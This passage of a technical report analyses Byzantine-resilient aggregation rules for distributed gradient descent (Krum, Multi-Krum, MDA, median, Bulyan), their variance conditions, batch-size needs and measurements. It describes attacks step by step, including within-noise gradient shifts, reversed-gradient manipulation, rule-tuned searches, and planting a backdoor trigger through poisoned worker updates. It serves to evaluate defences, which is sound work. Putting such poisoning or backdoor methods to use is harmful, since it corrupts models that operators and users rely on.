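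But 2σ² is the average squared distance between two honest vectors, and the diameter is the largest distance. The difference is small when the noise spreads over many parameters, because all the distances are then nearly equal, but it can be large otherwise. One example is a model with one parameter, bell-shaped noise, 25 workers, f = 5 and a ratio of 1.9, which is just inside the published limit. Five attackers can pull MDA's average output to about −0.5g by sending the lowest value it will still accept. The column headed "any noise" uses a bound on the diameter that holds for every distribution, 2(n − f)σ², and with this bound the advantage over Krum's shorter argument disappears. The published figure is probably closer to the truth for large models, but a ratio of 2 has not been proven safe.

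The coordinate-wise median's threshold oddly becomes more lenient as f rises. For each parameter, the median lies between two honest values, so its squared error is at most the largest honest squared error, and therefore at most the sum of all n − f of them, which has fewer terms when there are more attackers. Real tolerance cannot improve with more attackers, because an attacker can always behave honestly. The most lenient threshold, at the largest possible f, should therefore also hold for every smaller f. With 25 workers, that is f = 12 and a ratio of 1/13, or 0.077.

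Xie, Koyejo and Gupta prove in the 2019 paper that the median fails at high noise. With f at its maximum, the attackers all send values below every honest one wherever the true gradient is positive, and above every honest one wherever it is negative. The median then equals the honest value closest to theirs, which has the wrong sign if the noise in each parameter is large enough. Their theorem covers noise whose standard deviation exceeds √(n − f − 1) times the gradient in every parameter, or about 3.5 times for 25 workers. If the noise is bell-shaped and every parameter is equally noisy relative to its gradient, the attack works at a standard deviation of only about 0.6 times the gradient (a ratio of variance to squared gradient of about 0.36), because the lowest of 13 honest values is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean.

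### The convergence theorem assumes that noise disappears

All of these conditions concern a single round. To show that training as a whole succeeds, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the true gradients ∇Q(xₜ) converge to zero with probability one. Their assumptions are mostly routine:

- The loss is smooth and never negative.
- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite.
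- Honest gradients are correct on average, and their moments do not grow too fast as the parameters grow.
- Far from the origin, the gradient points roughly away from the origin, so that descent brings the model back.

The proof first uses the last of these to show that the model stays in a bounded region, then shows that the loss converges and the gradient goes to zero.

The remaining assumption is demanding because Krum's variance condition must hold at every x with the same α. Near any point where the gradient is zero, σ² must shrink to zero at least as fast as ‖g‖². This includes saddle points and peaks as well as the minimum where training should end. At the point itself, every honest worker must compute a gradient of exactly zero from whatever examples it draws. As Xie, Koyejo and Gupta remark, the better the training converges, the less likely it is to satisfy the assumption.

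In the parabola problem from the beginning, each example's loss is ½(x − a)², with the minima a spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true gradient at x is x, and the variance for a batch of b examples is 1/(3b) everywhere. With 25 workers, f = 5 and batches of 50, Krum's published condition holds only where |x| is greater than 0.92. The guarantee therefore ends soon after the model enters the region |x| < 1, where the examples' gradients differ in sign. This limit is proportional to 1/√b, so batches of 5,000 would lower it to 0.092, but it reaches zero only if each worker uses the entire data set.

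Ordinary averaging can converge even when the ratio is unbounded, although El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault defend the requirement in their 2020 paper by saying that an unbounded ratio would prevent convergence even without Byzantine workers. Guerraoui and colleagues point out that with f = 0 the algorithm converges to a local minimum whatever the batch size. The average of honest gradients equals g on average, however noisy it is, and shrinking steps let the errors cancel over time. Attackers can use the noise to push the output consistently in one direction, so the errors no longer cancel.

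### Models that fit every example

The assumption can hold for a model flexible enough to fit all its training data. Suppose the parabolas instead all have their minimum at zero and differ only in steepness, which is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Each example's gradient is then its steepness times x, so the noise shrinks along with the gradient, and the ratio of variance to squared gradient for a single example is 1/12 at every x except zero. A batch of 11 therefore meets Krum's published condition for 25 workers and f = 5 everywhere except at zero, where the gradient and the noise both vanish.

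Optimisation researchers call this situation, in which every example's gradient is zero at the minimum, interpolation. Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt (2018), in *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models*, study it together with a stronger property, the strong growth condition, under which the average squared length of a single example's gradient is at most ρ times ‖g‖² at every point. The average squared length is the variance plus ‖g‖², so the ratio of variance to ‖g‖² is at most ρ − 1 for one example and at most (ρ − 1)/b for a batch of b examples. Krum's condition then holds throughout training if each worker's batch is larger than 2K(ρ − 1).

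Whether this is useful depends on the size of ρ. Vaswani and colleagues prove that smooth convex losses with interpolation satisfy a weaker condition, which limits the noise by how far the loss is above its minimum instead of by the gradient. To derive strong growth from it, they also need the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. The strong growth constant ρ is then the weaker condition's constant multiplied by L/μ, where L measures how sharply the loss can curve and μ is the constant in the inequality. They describe μ as typically extremely small. If ρ were 1,000, each of the 25 workers would need batches of about 127,000 examples.

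Interpolation alone is thus not enough. *Localize, Restart, Accelerate* (2026) makes the same point for a broader class of losses, where interpolation implies strong growth only with an extra limit on how much the examples' gradients differ. Almost fitting the data is not enough either, because the ratio still goes to infinity at the solution if the noise there is small but positive. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) notes that even ordinary training with a constant step size stalls at a small noise floor in that case.

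Many real models do not come close to interpolation. A language model cannot predict every next word of its training text with certainty, because the same opening words continue in different ways. Similarly, an image classifier cannot fit contradictory labels. Some training runs also add noise on purpose. Guerraoui and colleagues consider workers that protect private data by adding random noise with variance s² to each of the d entries of their gradients. The variance is then at least ds² everywhere, including at the minimum, so they conclude that no aggregation rule's variance condition can hold at every point.

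### Settling for a region of small gradients

Blanchard and colleagues knew about the difficulty and suggest interpreting their theorem to mean that the model reaches a "basin" around points where ‖g‖ is at most √(2K)·σ and the loss is almost flat. This is reasonable to expect, but the theorem does not prove it, because its assumptions rule out such a basin.

Guerraoui and colleagues obtain a proof by requiring the variance condition only where the gradient is longer than some length h. With learning rates of 1/√t, bounded gradients and a smooth loss, they show that the smallest expected squared gradient length over T steps is at most the larger of h² and a term that shrinks roughly like (log T)/√T. If the variance never exceeds v², Krum can take h = √(2K)·v. In the parabola example, this is again 0.92, the point where the original condition stops holding.

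This guarantee is weaker than convergence in two ways. Attackers can do as they like with the update inside the region, and the theorem covers only the best step of the run. The model may reach a good point at step 4,000 and move away by step 10,000. The server doesn't have access to the true gradient, so it has to find the good step another way, such as by testing saved copies of the model on held-out data.

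Guerraoui and colleagues also saw reasonable accuracy in runs that violated even the relaxed condition. They suggest that the condition may be stricter than resilience requires, as Krum's constant certainly is, or that the attacks tried so far may be weaker than the worst case the theory allows for. In the second case, a stronger attack could still break those runs.

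## Measuring the variance and finding the batch size needed

The thresholds are useful only to an operator who knows the variance-to-norm ratio of their training run. Measuring this ratio takes little compute if every worker involved is honest. The denominator is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the true gradient g directly.

### Estimating the ratio in a trusted run

The operator trains the model on machines they control, saves a copy at some point, and computes n gradients from that copy, each on a fresh random batch of size b. One machine can compute them all in turn. Each gradient should go through whatever a real worker would do to it before sending, such as capping its length. The procedure is then:

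1. Compute the average V̄ of the n gradients.
2. Estimate the variance as σ² ≈ (‖V₁ − V̄‖² + … + ‖Vₙ − V̄‖²) / (n − 1).
3. Estimate the squared length of the true gradient as ‖g‖² ≈ ‖V̄‖² − σ²/n.
4. Repeat with new batches, average the results of steps 2 and 3 separately, and divide the first average by the second.
5. Do the same for copies saved at other points in training, and compare the largest ratio with the threshold for the chosen rule, n and f.

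Step 3 is easy to forget, but it is needed because the average V̄ of n gradients still contains noise with variance σ²/n. This noise makes the squared length of V̄ equal to ‖g‖² + σ²/n on average, instead of ‖g‖². Suppose the true ratio σ²/‖g‖² is 400 and n is 25. The squared length of V̄ is then about 17 times ‖g‖², and without the correction the estimated ratio is about 24. The uncorrected ratio can hardly exceed n, however noisy the gradients are.

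Step 4 averages before dividing because a single estimate of ‖g‖² is unreliable and can be negative. Merrill, Arora and colleagues saw negative values when they measured gradient noise in OLMo, a family of open language models, for *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They compared gradients from single documents with gradients from batches of 64, and averaged over 4,096 batches for each saved copy of the model. If the averaged estimate of ‖g‖² is still close to zero, the operator needs more batches before the ratio is meaningful.

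The variance can be measured without storing the gradients. The sum of squared distances in step 2 equals the sum of the squared lengths ‖Vᵢ‖² minus n‖V̄‖², so each worker needs to report only one number, and the server needs the length of the average. In ordinary data-parallel training, each GPU already holds its own gradient before the averaging and the common average after it, so the measurement adds almost no work. Aach and colleagues used this method to measure the noise scale, smoothing the two quantities separately over time instead of stopping to measure at saved copies of the model.

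Multiplying the measured ratio by b gives the gradient noise scale, which predicts the ratio at any other batch size. However, Aach and colleagues found that the measured noise scale of one GPT-style model changed nearly tenfold when they raised the learning rate by a factor of 8 or 16. An operator who changes the batch size usually changes the learning rate too, so it is worth measuring the ratio again with the final settings.

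For 25 workers and f = 5, Krum's published limit on the measured ratio is 0.0079. The shorter argument from the previous section gives a limit of 0.12, and the reversed-vector attack works above 0.64. Between 0.12 and 0.64, there is neither a proof that Krum is safe nor a simple attack that shows it is unsafe.

Some papers state these limits for the standard deviation instead of the variance. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021), for example, defines its ratio with σ, not σ², so a limit of 0.08 in that paper corresponds to 0.0064 here.

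### Why the server cannot measure it during an attack

Guerraoui and colleagues call the variance condition the only verifiable condition known to guarantee Byzantine resilience, since resilience itself depends on vectors that attackers can choose freely. But the condition depends only on the honest gradients, which a server under attack cannot identify. If it could, it could average them without a robust rule.

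Attackers can distort the estimated ratio in either direction. Suppose 20 honest workers have a ratio of 400, and five attackers all send the same vector, which is at right angles to g and as long as a typical honest gradient. The server's estimate of ‖g‖² rises to 14 times its true value, because identical vectors raise the estimate just as a shared gradient would. The estimated ratio falls from 400 to about 28. A single attacker can also make the estimated ratio arbitrarily large by sending one enormous vector. If the server responded by ordering larger batches, it would waste the workers' computation.

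Filtering the vectors before measuring their variance does not solve the problem. Krum and similar rules keep the vectors that lie closest together, so these vary less than the honest workers' vectors, and some may come from Byzantine workers.

A server that holds trusted training data can compute its own gradients at the current parameters, using the procedure above. Many runs would have enough compute to do this every few hundred rounds. The result is more informative than a measurement from an earlier trusted run, because attackers may have pushed the model to parameters that the trusted run never reached. Researchers who simulate an attack know which workers are honest, so they can measure the ratio among those workers during the attack.

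### Two measurements on small image models

El Mhamdi and colleagues made the first of these measurements in their 2019 paper on untrusted servers. They trained small image classifiers and estimated the ratio over the first 100 training steps for several batch sizes up to 256. They compared the average with the limits for Multi-Krum and minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), assuming either one or five Byzantine workers.

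Multi-Krum's condition failed at every batch size tested. With 18 workers and f = 5, it requires a ratio below 0.007. MDA's condition held with f = 1 at ordinary batch sizes such as 32 and 128, but with f = 5 it failed even at 256, because with 18 workers its limit is about 43 times stricter for five attackers than for one.

They blamed the unmet condition for a loss of accuracy. In a run with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, MDA reached about 40% accuracy, compared with 67% without an attack. The positive result for f = 1 is less secure than it looks because it covers only the first 100 steps, before the gradient has had much time to shrink.

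In their 2020 paper on momentum, El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the ratio throughout training and under attack. They used two models:

- a network of about 80,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), with 51 workers, batches of 83 images, and 12 or 24 attackers
- a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, with 25 workers, batches of 50 images, and 5 or 11 attackers

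The experiments tested two attacks against Krum (in its averaging form), the coordinate-wise median and Bulyan, with five random seeds per setting, for a total of 400 attacked runs. In 394 of them, Krum's condition did not hold for a single step. In the other six, all on CIFAR-10, no condition held for more than four of the 3,000 steps. Half of the attacked runs used worker momentum, which is meant to lower the ratio, so the conditions failed even with that protection.

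The ratio was often ten to a hundred times higher than the published condition allows, or roughly 0.08 to 0.8 for 25 workers and f = 5. At 0.08, the ratio is still within the 0.12 limit of the shorter argument, so Krum's average output would point in a useful direction even though the published condition fails. At 0.8, it is above 0.64, where an attacker can make Krum choose a reversed vector. The 394 of 400 runs that failed the condition therefore include both harmless and dangerous cases.

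The conference version, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021), expanded the experiments to 736 configurations, six defences and 3,680 runs. Its abstract still identifies the need for a low ratio as the main weakness of existing defences, but does not repeat or update the count of 394, so that figure is best cited as a result of the 2020 version.

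Both studies are several years old and used models that are tiny by current standards. They are good evidence that researchers were testing these rules outside their guarantees, but they provide little evidence about the ratio in a large language model.

### The batch size each worker needs

The variance-to-norm ratio is the noise scale N divided by b, so Krum's published condition, 2Kσ² < ‖g‖², becomes

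b > 2K · N

Each worker's batch must be more than 2K times the gradient noise scale N. For 25 workers and f = 5, 2K is about 127. The next table gives the required batch per worker as a multiple of N for the settings in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' experiments. The fifth column gives the batch below which the aggregation rule selects the reversed vector.

| n | f | Krum, published condition | Krum, shorter argument | Krum picks the reversed vector below | MDA, as published |
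|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 127 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 11 | 3,438 | 76 | 11 | 4.9 |
| 51 | 12 | 551 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
| 51 | 24 | 31,206 | 154 | 24 | 6.3 |

In the measured CIFAR-10 runs, the ratios were 10 to 100 times too high with batches of 50, so meeting the published condition would have taken batches of 500 to 5,000 images per worker. These batch sizes correspond to a noise scale of about 4 to 40 images, far below the tens of thousands that Aach and colleagues measured for ResNets on the same data set. Part of the gap probably arises because attacked models learn little, so their loss stays high, and the noise scale is lower when the loss is high.

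Take the classifier with a noise scale of 20,000 images again, now with 25 workers and f = 5. The formula asks for batches of about 2.5 million images, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Drawing without replacement lowers the variance, and the condition becomes

1/b − 1/D < 1/(2K · N)

where D is the number of training examples. The solution is a batch of about 49,000 images, or 98% of the data, for every worker at every step. The shorter argument still asks for 78%.

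At that point the workers are nearly repeating one another's computation. If every worker used the whole data set, all honest workers would send the same vector (apart from rounding), and the server could take a majority vote. Distance-based rules are supposed to avoid this redundancy.

### Where extra samples stop helping

Even when data is unlimited, larger batches eventually become a poor use of computation. A short calculation, based on the analysis by McCandlish and colleagues, shows where. Suppose the loss curves by the same amount h in every direction, and the server averages honest gradients computed from B examples in total. A step of size γ lowers the loss on average by

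γ‖g‖² − ½γ²h‖g‖²(1 + N/B)

The first term is the decrease in loss from moving downhill. The second is the increase from overshooting, which noise makes larger. With the best choice of γ, the loss falls by ‖g‖²/(2h) divided by (1 + N/B), so at B = N each step makes half the progress of a noiseless step. Increasing B further can at most double the progress per step, while the number of examples needed for the same progress grows in proportion to B + N.

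The critical batch size, the point where returns diminish, refers to the whole run, while the variance condition applies to each worker separately. If 25 workers each use a batch of 127 noise scales, the total batch is about 3,200 noise scales. The run then uses roughly 1,600 times as many examples as it would at B = N, but makes less than twice the progress per step.

A better proof could not close the gap completely, because with 25 workers and f = 5, Krum accepts the reversed vector whenever each worker's batch is below 1.6 noise scales. Staying above that threshold requires a total batch of at least 39 noise scales, which uses 20 times as many examples for the same progress. The most efficient way to make Krum's condition realistic is to reduce the noise without using more data, such as by using worker momentum.

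MDA is an exception when there are few attackers. With 25 workers and f = 1, its published condition requires only 0.014 noise scales per worker, or 0.35 in total, which is an efficient batch size. This fits the 2019 measurement, where MDA passed with one attacker. The stricter version, which holds for any noise, requires 0.33 per worker, or about eight in total.

### Measurements on language models

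Two recent studies measured the noise scales of language models. Aach and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 22 million to one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text. In well-tuned runs, the noise scale was between half a million and one million tokens at the end of training.

At one million tokens, Krum's published condition for 25 workers and f = 5 requires 127 million tokens per worker per step. The workers would together process 3.2 billion tokens per update, so the 20-billion-token run would consist of six updates. Under the shorter argument, each worker needs 8.6 million tokens, which allows about 93 updates, still too few to train a language model.

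Merrill and colleagues found much lower noise scales for OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. They also measured the critical batch size directly, by continuing training from each checkpoint with several batch sizes and looking for the largest one that matched the loss of the smaller ones after two billion tokens. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower.

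If it was four documents, or three orders of magnitude lower, Krum's published condition would require about 510 documents per worker, or 12,700 for 25 workers, which is about three times the critical batch size. The shorter argument would require only 35 per worker, or 860 in total, which is well within the efficient range. If the OLMo measurements are typical, Krum could therefore have a real guarantee in some language-model runs.

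The two studies are hard to reconcile fully. One million tokens is about 240 OLMo-sized documents, far more than four. The studies used different models, data and learning rates, and changing the learning rate alone shifted Aach and colleagues' figure by nearly a factor of ten. An operator should measure their own run before relying on either number.

Merrill and colleagues criticise the use of the noise scale to predict the critical batch size. The prediction assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in all directions, while language models normally train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. Aach and colleagues also found that the prediction was too low for language and diffusion models and too high for image classifiers. These objections apply to the comparison with efficient batch sizes but not to the requirement b > 2K · N, because the variance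 condition involves the noise scale itself. However, Krum's convergence theorem covers only plain gradient descent, so its guarantee does not extend to training with Adam.

An operator can make an initial estimate of a large model's noise scale using a small model. Aach and colleagues found that models of different widths had similar noise scales at the same training loss, provided that the learning rates and initial parameters were scaled appropriately for each width. But the noise scale rises as the loss falls, and a large model reaches lower losses than a small one, so measurements on the small model will not cover the noisiest part of the large model's run.

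### Noise added for privacy

Workers that add random noise to protect private data need even larger batches. The usual standard for this protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the distribution of what a worker sends. The parameters ε and δ set the limit, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

In the method Guerraoui and colleagues study, every example's gradient has length at most C, if necessary because the worker shortens it. Replacing one example can then move a batch average by at most 2C/b. To hide a change of that size, the worker adds bell-shaped noise to each of the d entries, with a standard deviation of about (2C/(bε))·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)). The total variance of the added noise is d times the square of this. Krum's condition becomes

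N/b + 8·d·C²·ln(1.25/δ) / (b²·ε²·‖g‖²) < 1/(2K)

The first term is ordinary sampling noise, and the second is the noise added for privacy. A larger batch reduces the second term faster than the first, because each example has less influence on the average. However, the second term grows with the number of parameters and rises sharply as the gradient shrinks.

For the digit classifier with 80,000 parameters, 25 workers, f = 5, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the privacy term alone requires a batch of more than 67,000 images, but MNIST has only 60,000 for training. This is the most favourable case, in which the true gradient has length C, the longest it can be. Guerraoui and colleagues also give a tighter calculation that needs less noise when the batch is a small part of the data set. Even with this calculation, the published condition fails at every batch size up to the full set.

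With the shorter argument and that tighter calculation, each worker needs only about 3,000 images in this favourable case, before counting the sampling noise. But once the gradient shrinks to a tenth of C, the privacy term is a hundred times larger, and even the full data set is not enough. A model with 100 times as many parameters would need roughly ten times the batch size wherever the privacy term dominates and the simpler noise formula applies.

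Guerraoui and colleagues nevertheless recommend larger batches when training must be both private and Byzantine-resilient. In their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the batch size and the choice of aggregation rule clearly affected accuracy under attack, although neither matters much in most settings with only one of these requirements.

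## Testing a rule with attacks hidden among honest gradients

A model may still learn well under attack when its training run fails a variance condition. Researchers test this by simulating Byzantine workers and recording how well the model learns, and the result depends on the attack they choose. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) lists the false gradients that earlier papers used. For Multi-Krum, it lists only a random vector with very high variance. Xie and colleagues add that Krum's inventors tried a reversed gradient scaled to be very long. Both vectors lie far from the honest ones, so a distance-based rule discards them easily. Two attacks published in 2019 are harder to catch because they place the false vectors within the normal range of noise in honest gradients.

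### A small shift in every parameter

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, had attackers estimate the average μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of the honest values for each parameter j. All the attackers then send the same vector, whose entry for parameter j is

μⱼ + z·σⱼ

The number z is the same for every parameter and sets how far the false vector lies from the honest average.

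Their formula for z aims at the coordinate-wise median. The attackers want their own value to be the median, so a majority of the n values must lie at or beyond it. They supply f of these themselves and need s honest workers whose noise happens to carry them even further out:

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

The brackets mean rounding down. The attackers then take the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. With 50 workers, 24 of them attackers, s is 26 − 24 = 2. The fraction is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

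This slightly overstates how large a shift the attackers can hide, because the two outliers must come from the 26 honest workers, not from all 50. Only 4% of a bell curve lies above 1.75 standard deviations, which is about one worker in 26. The conference version seems to correct this, judging by a formula in a referee's NeurIPS review of *A Little Is Enough* (2019). That formula uses the fraction (n − f − s)/(n − f), which counts only honest workers. In the example it is 24/26 = 0.923, and z falls to about 1.43. When comparing results for this attack, it helps to check which z the experiments used.

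The attackers can estimate the averages and standard deviations without seeing the honest workers' gradients. Each can compute an honest gradient from its own data, and they can pool the results.

### Why Krum accepts the shifted vector

Suppose the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every parameter, and spread over so many parameters that squared distances stay close to their averages. The squared distance between two honest vectors is then about 2σ². The shift has squared length z²σ², because the variances of the parameters add up to σ². The false vector is therefore at a squared distance of about (1 + z²)σ² from each honest vector and zero from its copies.

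With 51 workers and f = 12, a Krum score adds up 37 squared distances. A false vector has 11 copies of itself at distance zero, so only 26 honest vectors add to its score, which is 26(1 + z²)σ². If z is above 1, an honest vector's 37 nearest neighbours are all honest, and its score is 74σ². Krum therefore selects the false vector if 1 + z² is below 74/26, or z below about 1.36. For any n and f, the limit is

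z² < (n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)

If z is below 1, the false vector is closer to every honest vector than the honest vectors are to one another, so the rule selects it even when only one attacker sends it.

The table compares this limit with the two versions of the published formula.

| n | f | z, first formula | z, conference formula | Krum accepts z up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
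| 25 | 11 | 1.41 | 1.07 | 3.3 |
| 51 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| 51 | 24 | 1.76 | 1.45 | 4.9 |

In every row, Krum accepts a shift more than twice as large as the formula gives, so using the formula's z makes for a fairly weak test of Krum.

The attackers lose little by estimating the average from their own data. With 12 attackers, the error in this estimate adds σ²/12 to each squared distance from an honest vector, which lowers the limit from 1.36 to about 1.33.

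A shift with z below 1 does damage even though the false vector is closer to the true gradient than a typical honest vector is. The attackers repeat the shift over many steps, and unlike honest noise, it does not cancel. They could also concentrate the whole shift in a single parameter, because Krum measures only the total distance.

### A gradient that points backwards

Unlike the shift in *A Little Is Enough*, which ignores the gradient's direction, the reversed-vector attack of Xie and colleagues points directly against it. In this attack, which set the limit on Krum's tolerance earlier in this report, the attackers send −ε times the average of the honest gradients, where ε is positive. Xie and colleagues call this inner product manipulation because it makes the inner product of the update and the true gradient negative. A rule that only keeps its output within some distance of the true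 gradient cannot prevent this if that distance is greater than the gradient's length.

One of their examples has nine workers and one parameter. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217, and three attackers send −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then outputs the value with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of each −0.1 are the other two copies of −0.1, followed by 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244. The best honest value, 0, scores 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1 and the model moves in the wrong direction.

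The limit on z also covers this attack. The vector −εg is at a distance of (1 + ε)‖g‖ from the true gradient g, and for Krum it makes no difference in which direction the false vector lies. Krum therefore selects it if

(1 + ε)² < (σ²/‖g‖²) · (n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)

For a tiny ε, this is the limit given earlier, a ratio of about 0.64 for 25 workers and f = 5. A reversed gradient of full length (ε = 1) needs a ratio four times as high, about 2.5.

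Krum's published limit for this setting, 0.0079, is about 80 times stricter than 0.64. The next table shows what attackers can achieve between these two values if they know the true gradient and send the vector that lies as far back from it as Krum will accept. It gives the resulting average update as a multiple of the true gradient. Multi-Krum averages 18 vectors here, including all five false ones, but the 13 honest ones dilute their effect.

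| Variance-to-norm ratio | Krum's update | Multi-Krum's update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0079 | 0.89 g | 0.97 g |
| 0.1 | 0.60 g | 0.89 g |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.72 g |
| 4 | −1.5 g | 0.30 g |
| 400 | −24 g | −6 g |

At a ratio of 0.1, the run misses the published condition by a factor of 13, yet this attack shortens Krum's steps by only 40%. Violating the condition lets attackers do damage, but how much depends on the ratio. At the ratios El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured on small models, roughly 0.08 to 0.8, the effect ranges from mild damage to a slightly reversed update. Multi-Krum's update reverses only above a ratio of about 8, which is another reason to prefer it.

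These figures are for attackers who all send the same vector. A better-chosen set of vectors might do more harm, so the table does not give an upper limit.

Xie and colleagues also prove a theorem giving conditions under which the attack works on Krum, for the largest f that Krum allows. It assumes that every honest gradient lies within ‖v̄‖ of the honest average v̄, and that no two honest gradients are closer together than ε‖v̄‖. It then requires more than 2(2 + ε)²/ε² + 2 honest workers, which is 52 for ε = 0.5 and 884 for ε = 0.1. In practice, they broke Krum with only 14 honest workers.

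### What happened to trained models

Baruch and colleagues trained small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, like those in the previous section, with 51 workers. Without attackers, the models reached 96.1% accuracy on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues recorded the best test accuracy at any point in the run, which overstates the final accuracy of a model that peaks early and then gets worse.

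They first measured how much damage the shift does without a robust rule, by having all 51 workers send shifted values to a server that averages them.

| Shift z | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

The attack does much more damage on CIFAR-10, the harder task, than on MNIST. The paper's explanation is that workers on MNIST quickly agree on the gradient's direction, so a shift measured in standard deviations is small, while workers on CIFAR-10 disagree more.

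They then tested the defences on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the workers attacking and z = 1. Krum lost 66% of its accuracy, Bulyan 52% and the trimmed mean 45%, while plain averaging lost only 28%. These must be relative losses, since the original accuracy was 59.6%. Krum's final accuracy was therefore about 20%, close to the 20.9% for a run in which every worker sends the shifted vector. That would be expected if Krum chose a false vector in nearly every round. The calculation above predicts this, since with ten attackers Krum accepts shifts of up to about 1.26.

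Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when 5% of the workers, or two or three machines, were attacking. The calculation explains this loss too, because two attackers are enough at z = 1.

On MNIST, the agreement is worse. With 12 attackers and z = 1.5, Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the false vector and did worst of all the rules, although it should have rejected any shift above the limit of 1.36. Real gradients probably do not explain the difference. Their noise is often concentrated in a few directions, so the best honest score falls below the average, which makes the attack harder. The software might explain it, since a server that summed distances instead of squared distances would accept shifts up to 1.75. Because 1.36 is a calculated limit, an operator should not rely on it as a safety margin.

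Bulyan's poor result has a simpler explanation. Its selection step keeps only 27 of the 51 vectors. If those include all 12 false vectors, the proportion of false vectors rises from 24% to 44% before the coordinate-wise step.

### Why averaging did best

Averaging beat every defence in these tests because it dilutes the attackers' shift, which is also why Multi-Krum beats Krum. If 24% of the workers shift their values by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations, while Krum's output moves by the full 1.5.

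Averaging is still not a good choice, because this attack was not designed for it and a single worker can control the average. Baruch and colleagues point out that attackers who do not know the server's rule could hedge by assigning one worker to attack the average and the rest to send the shifted vector. The comparison shows that a selection rule can do worse than averaging under a given attack, so a test should always include averaging as a baseline.

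Attackers can also use the permitted shift to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In one experiment, the trigger was a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in the corner of an image, and the attackers wanted the model to assign every such image to class 0. They trained a copy of the model on images with the trigger, kept each parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest average, and sent the result. With 12 of 51 workers attacking on CIFAR-10, the model assigned 95% of images with the trigger to class 0 under Krum, 84% under Bulyan and 81% under the trimmed mean. Accuracy on normal images fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%, a loss that someone training a new model might not notice.

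Under averaging, this backdoor's trigger worked on only 7% of CIFAR-10 images. But in a separate MNIST experiment with a larger shift and more weight on the backdoor, the trigger worked on every image under averaging, and accuracy on normal images was still 95.6%.

The referees disagreed about how much this proves. One asked whether the message, that defences fail outside their assumptions, was "somehow a tautology", and wanted a proper analysis of the variance. Another noted that the paper left out whether the 12 attackers had used only their own data, which matters for the claim that they need no access to honest gradients. A third objected to the small scale of the tests. The first complaint is the strongest, because without a measured variance-to-norm ratio nobody can tell how a result would carry over to another run.

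### Median and Krum fail in opposite ways

Xie and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, batches of 50 images and a small convolutional network. They started the attack after a period of normal training and averaged the results over ten runs. Twelve workers attacked in the tests of the coordinate-wise median, and 11 in the tests of Krum.

The median and Krum failed at different values of ε. The median failed for positive ε, and the theorem described earlier implies that large values are the most dangerous. With ε = 0 the attackers sent vectors of zeros, and training stalled. The median withstood ε = −10, where the attackers sent a magnified version of the correct gradient. Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood 10, where the reversed vector was long enough to stand out. This also explains why Krum had passed its inventors' test with a long reversed gradient.

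The results also roughly bound the noise in the run. With 25 workers and f = 11, Krum accepts a reversed vector if (1 + ε)² is less than 11 times the variance-to-norm ratio. The attack succeeded at ε = 1 and failed at ε = 10, so the ratio was between about 0.36 and 11. This interval overlaps the upper part of the range that El-Mhamdi and colleagues later measured with the same number of workers, batch size and data set.

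A pre-2019 test of the median showed no failure because its attackers only changed labels, replacing each digit k with 9 − k. Xie and colleagues suggest that such false gradients fall on both sides of the honest values and partly cancel. To move a median, the attackers must all be on the same side.

### Attacks tuned to the rule

The 2019 attacks follow a fixed procedure. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) instead describes an attack that searches for the most harmful vector a particular rule will accept. The attackers start from an average of honest gradients and choose a harmful direction, such as the reverse of that average. They then run the server's rule themselves on candidate vectors, moving further in the harmful direction when the rule accepts a candidate and back when it does not. The step halves each time, so the search quickly settles on the largest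 shift the rule accepts.

Against Krum, all attackers send the same vector and find the limit on z by trial, without assuming anything about the noise. Against Multi-Krum, they look for the largest shift at which the rule still selects all their vectors.

Attackers who do not know the rule can use two variants:

- **Min-Max** keeps the false vector's largest distance from any honest gradient no greater than the largest distance between two honest gradients.
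- **Min-Sum** keeps the sum of its squared distances to the honest gradients no greater than the largest such sum for any honest gradient.

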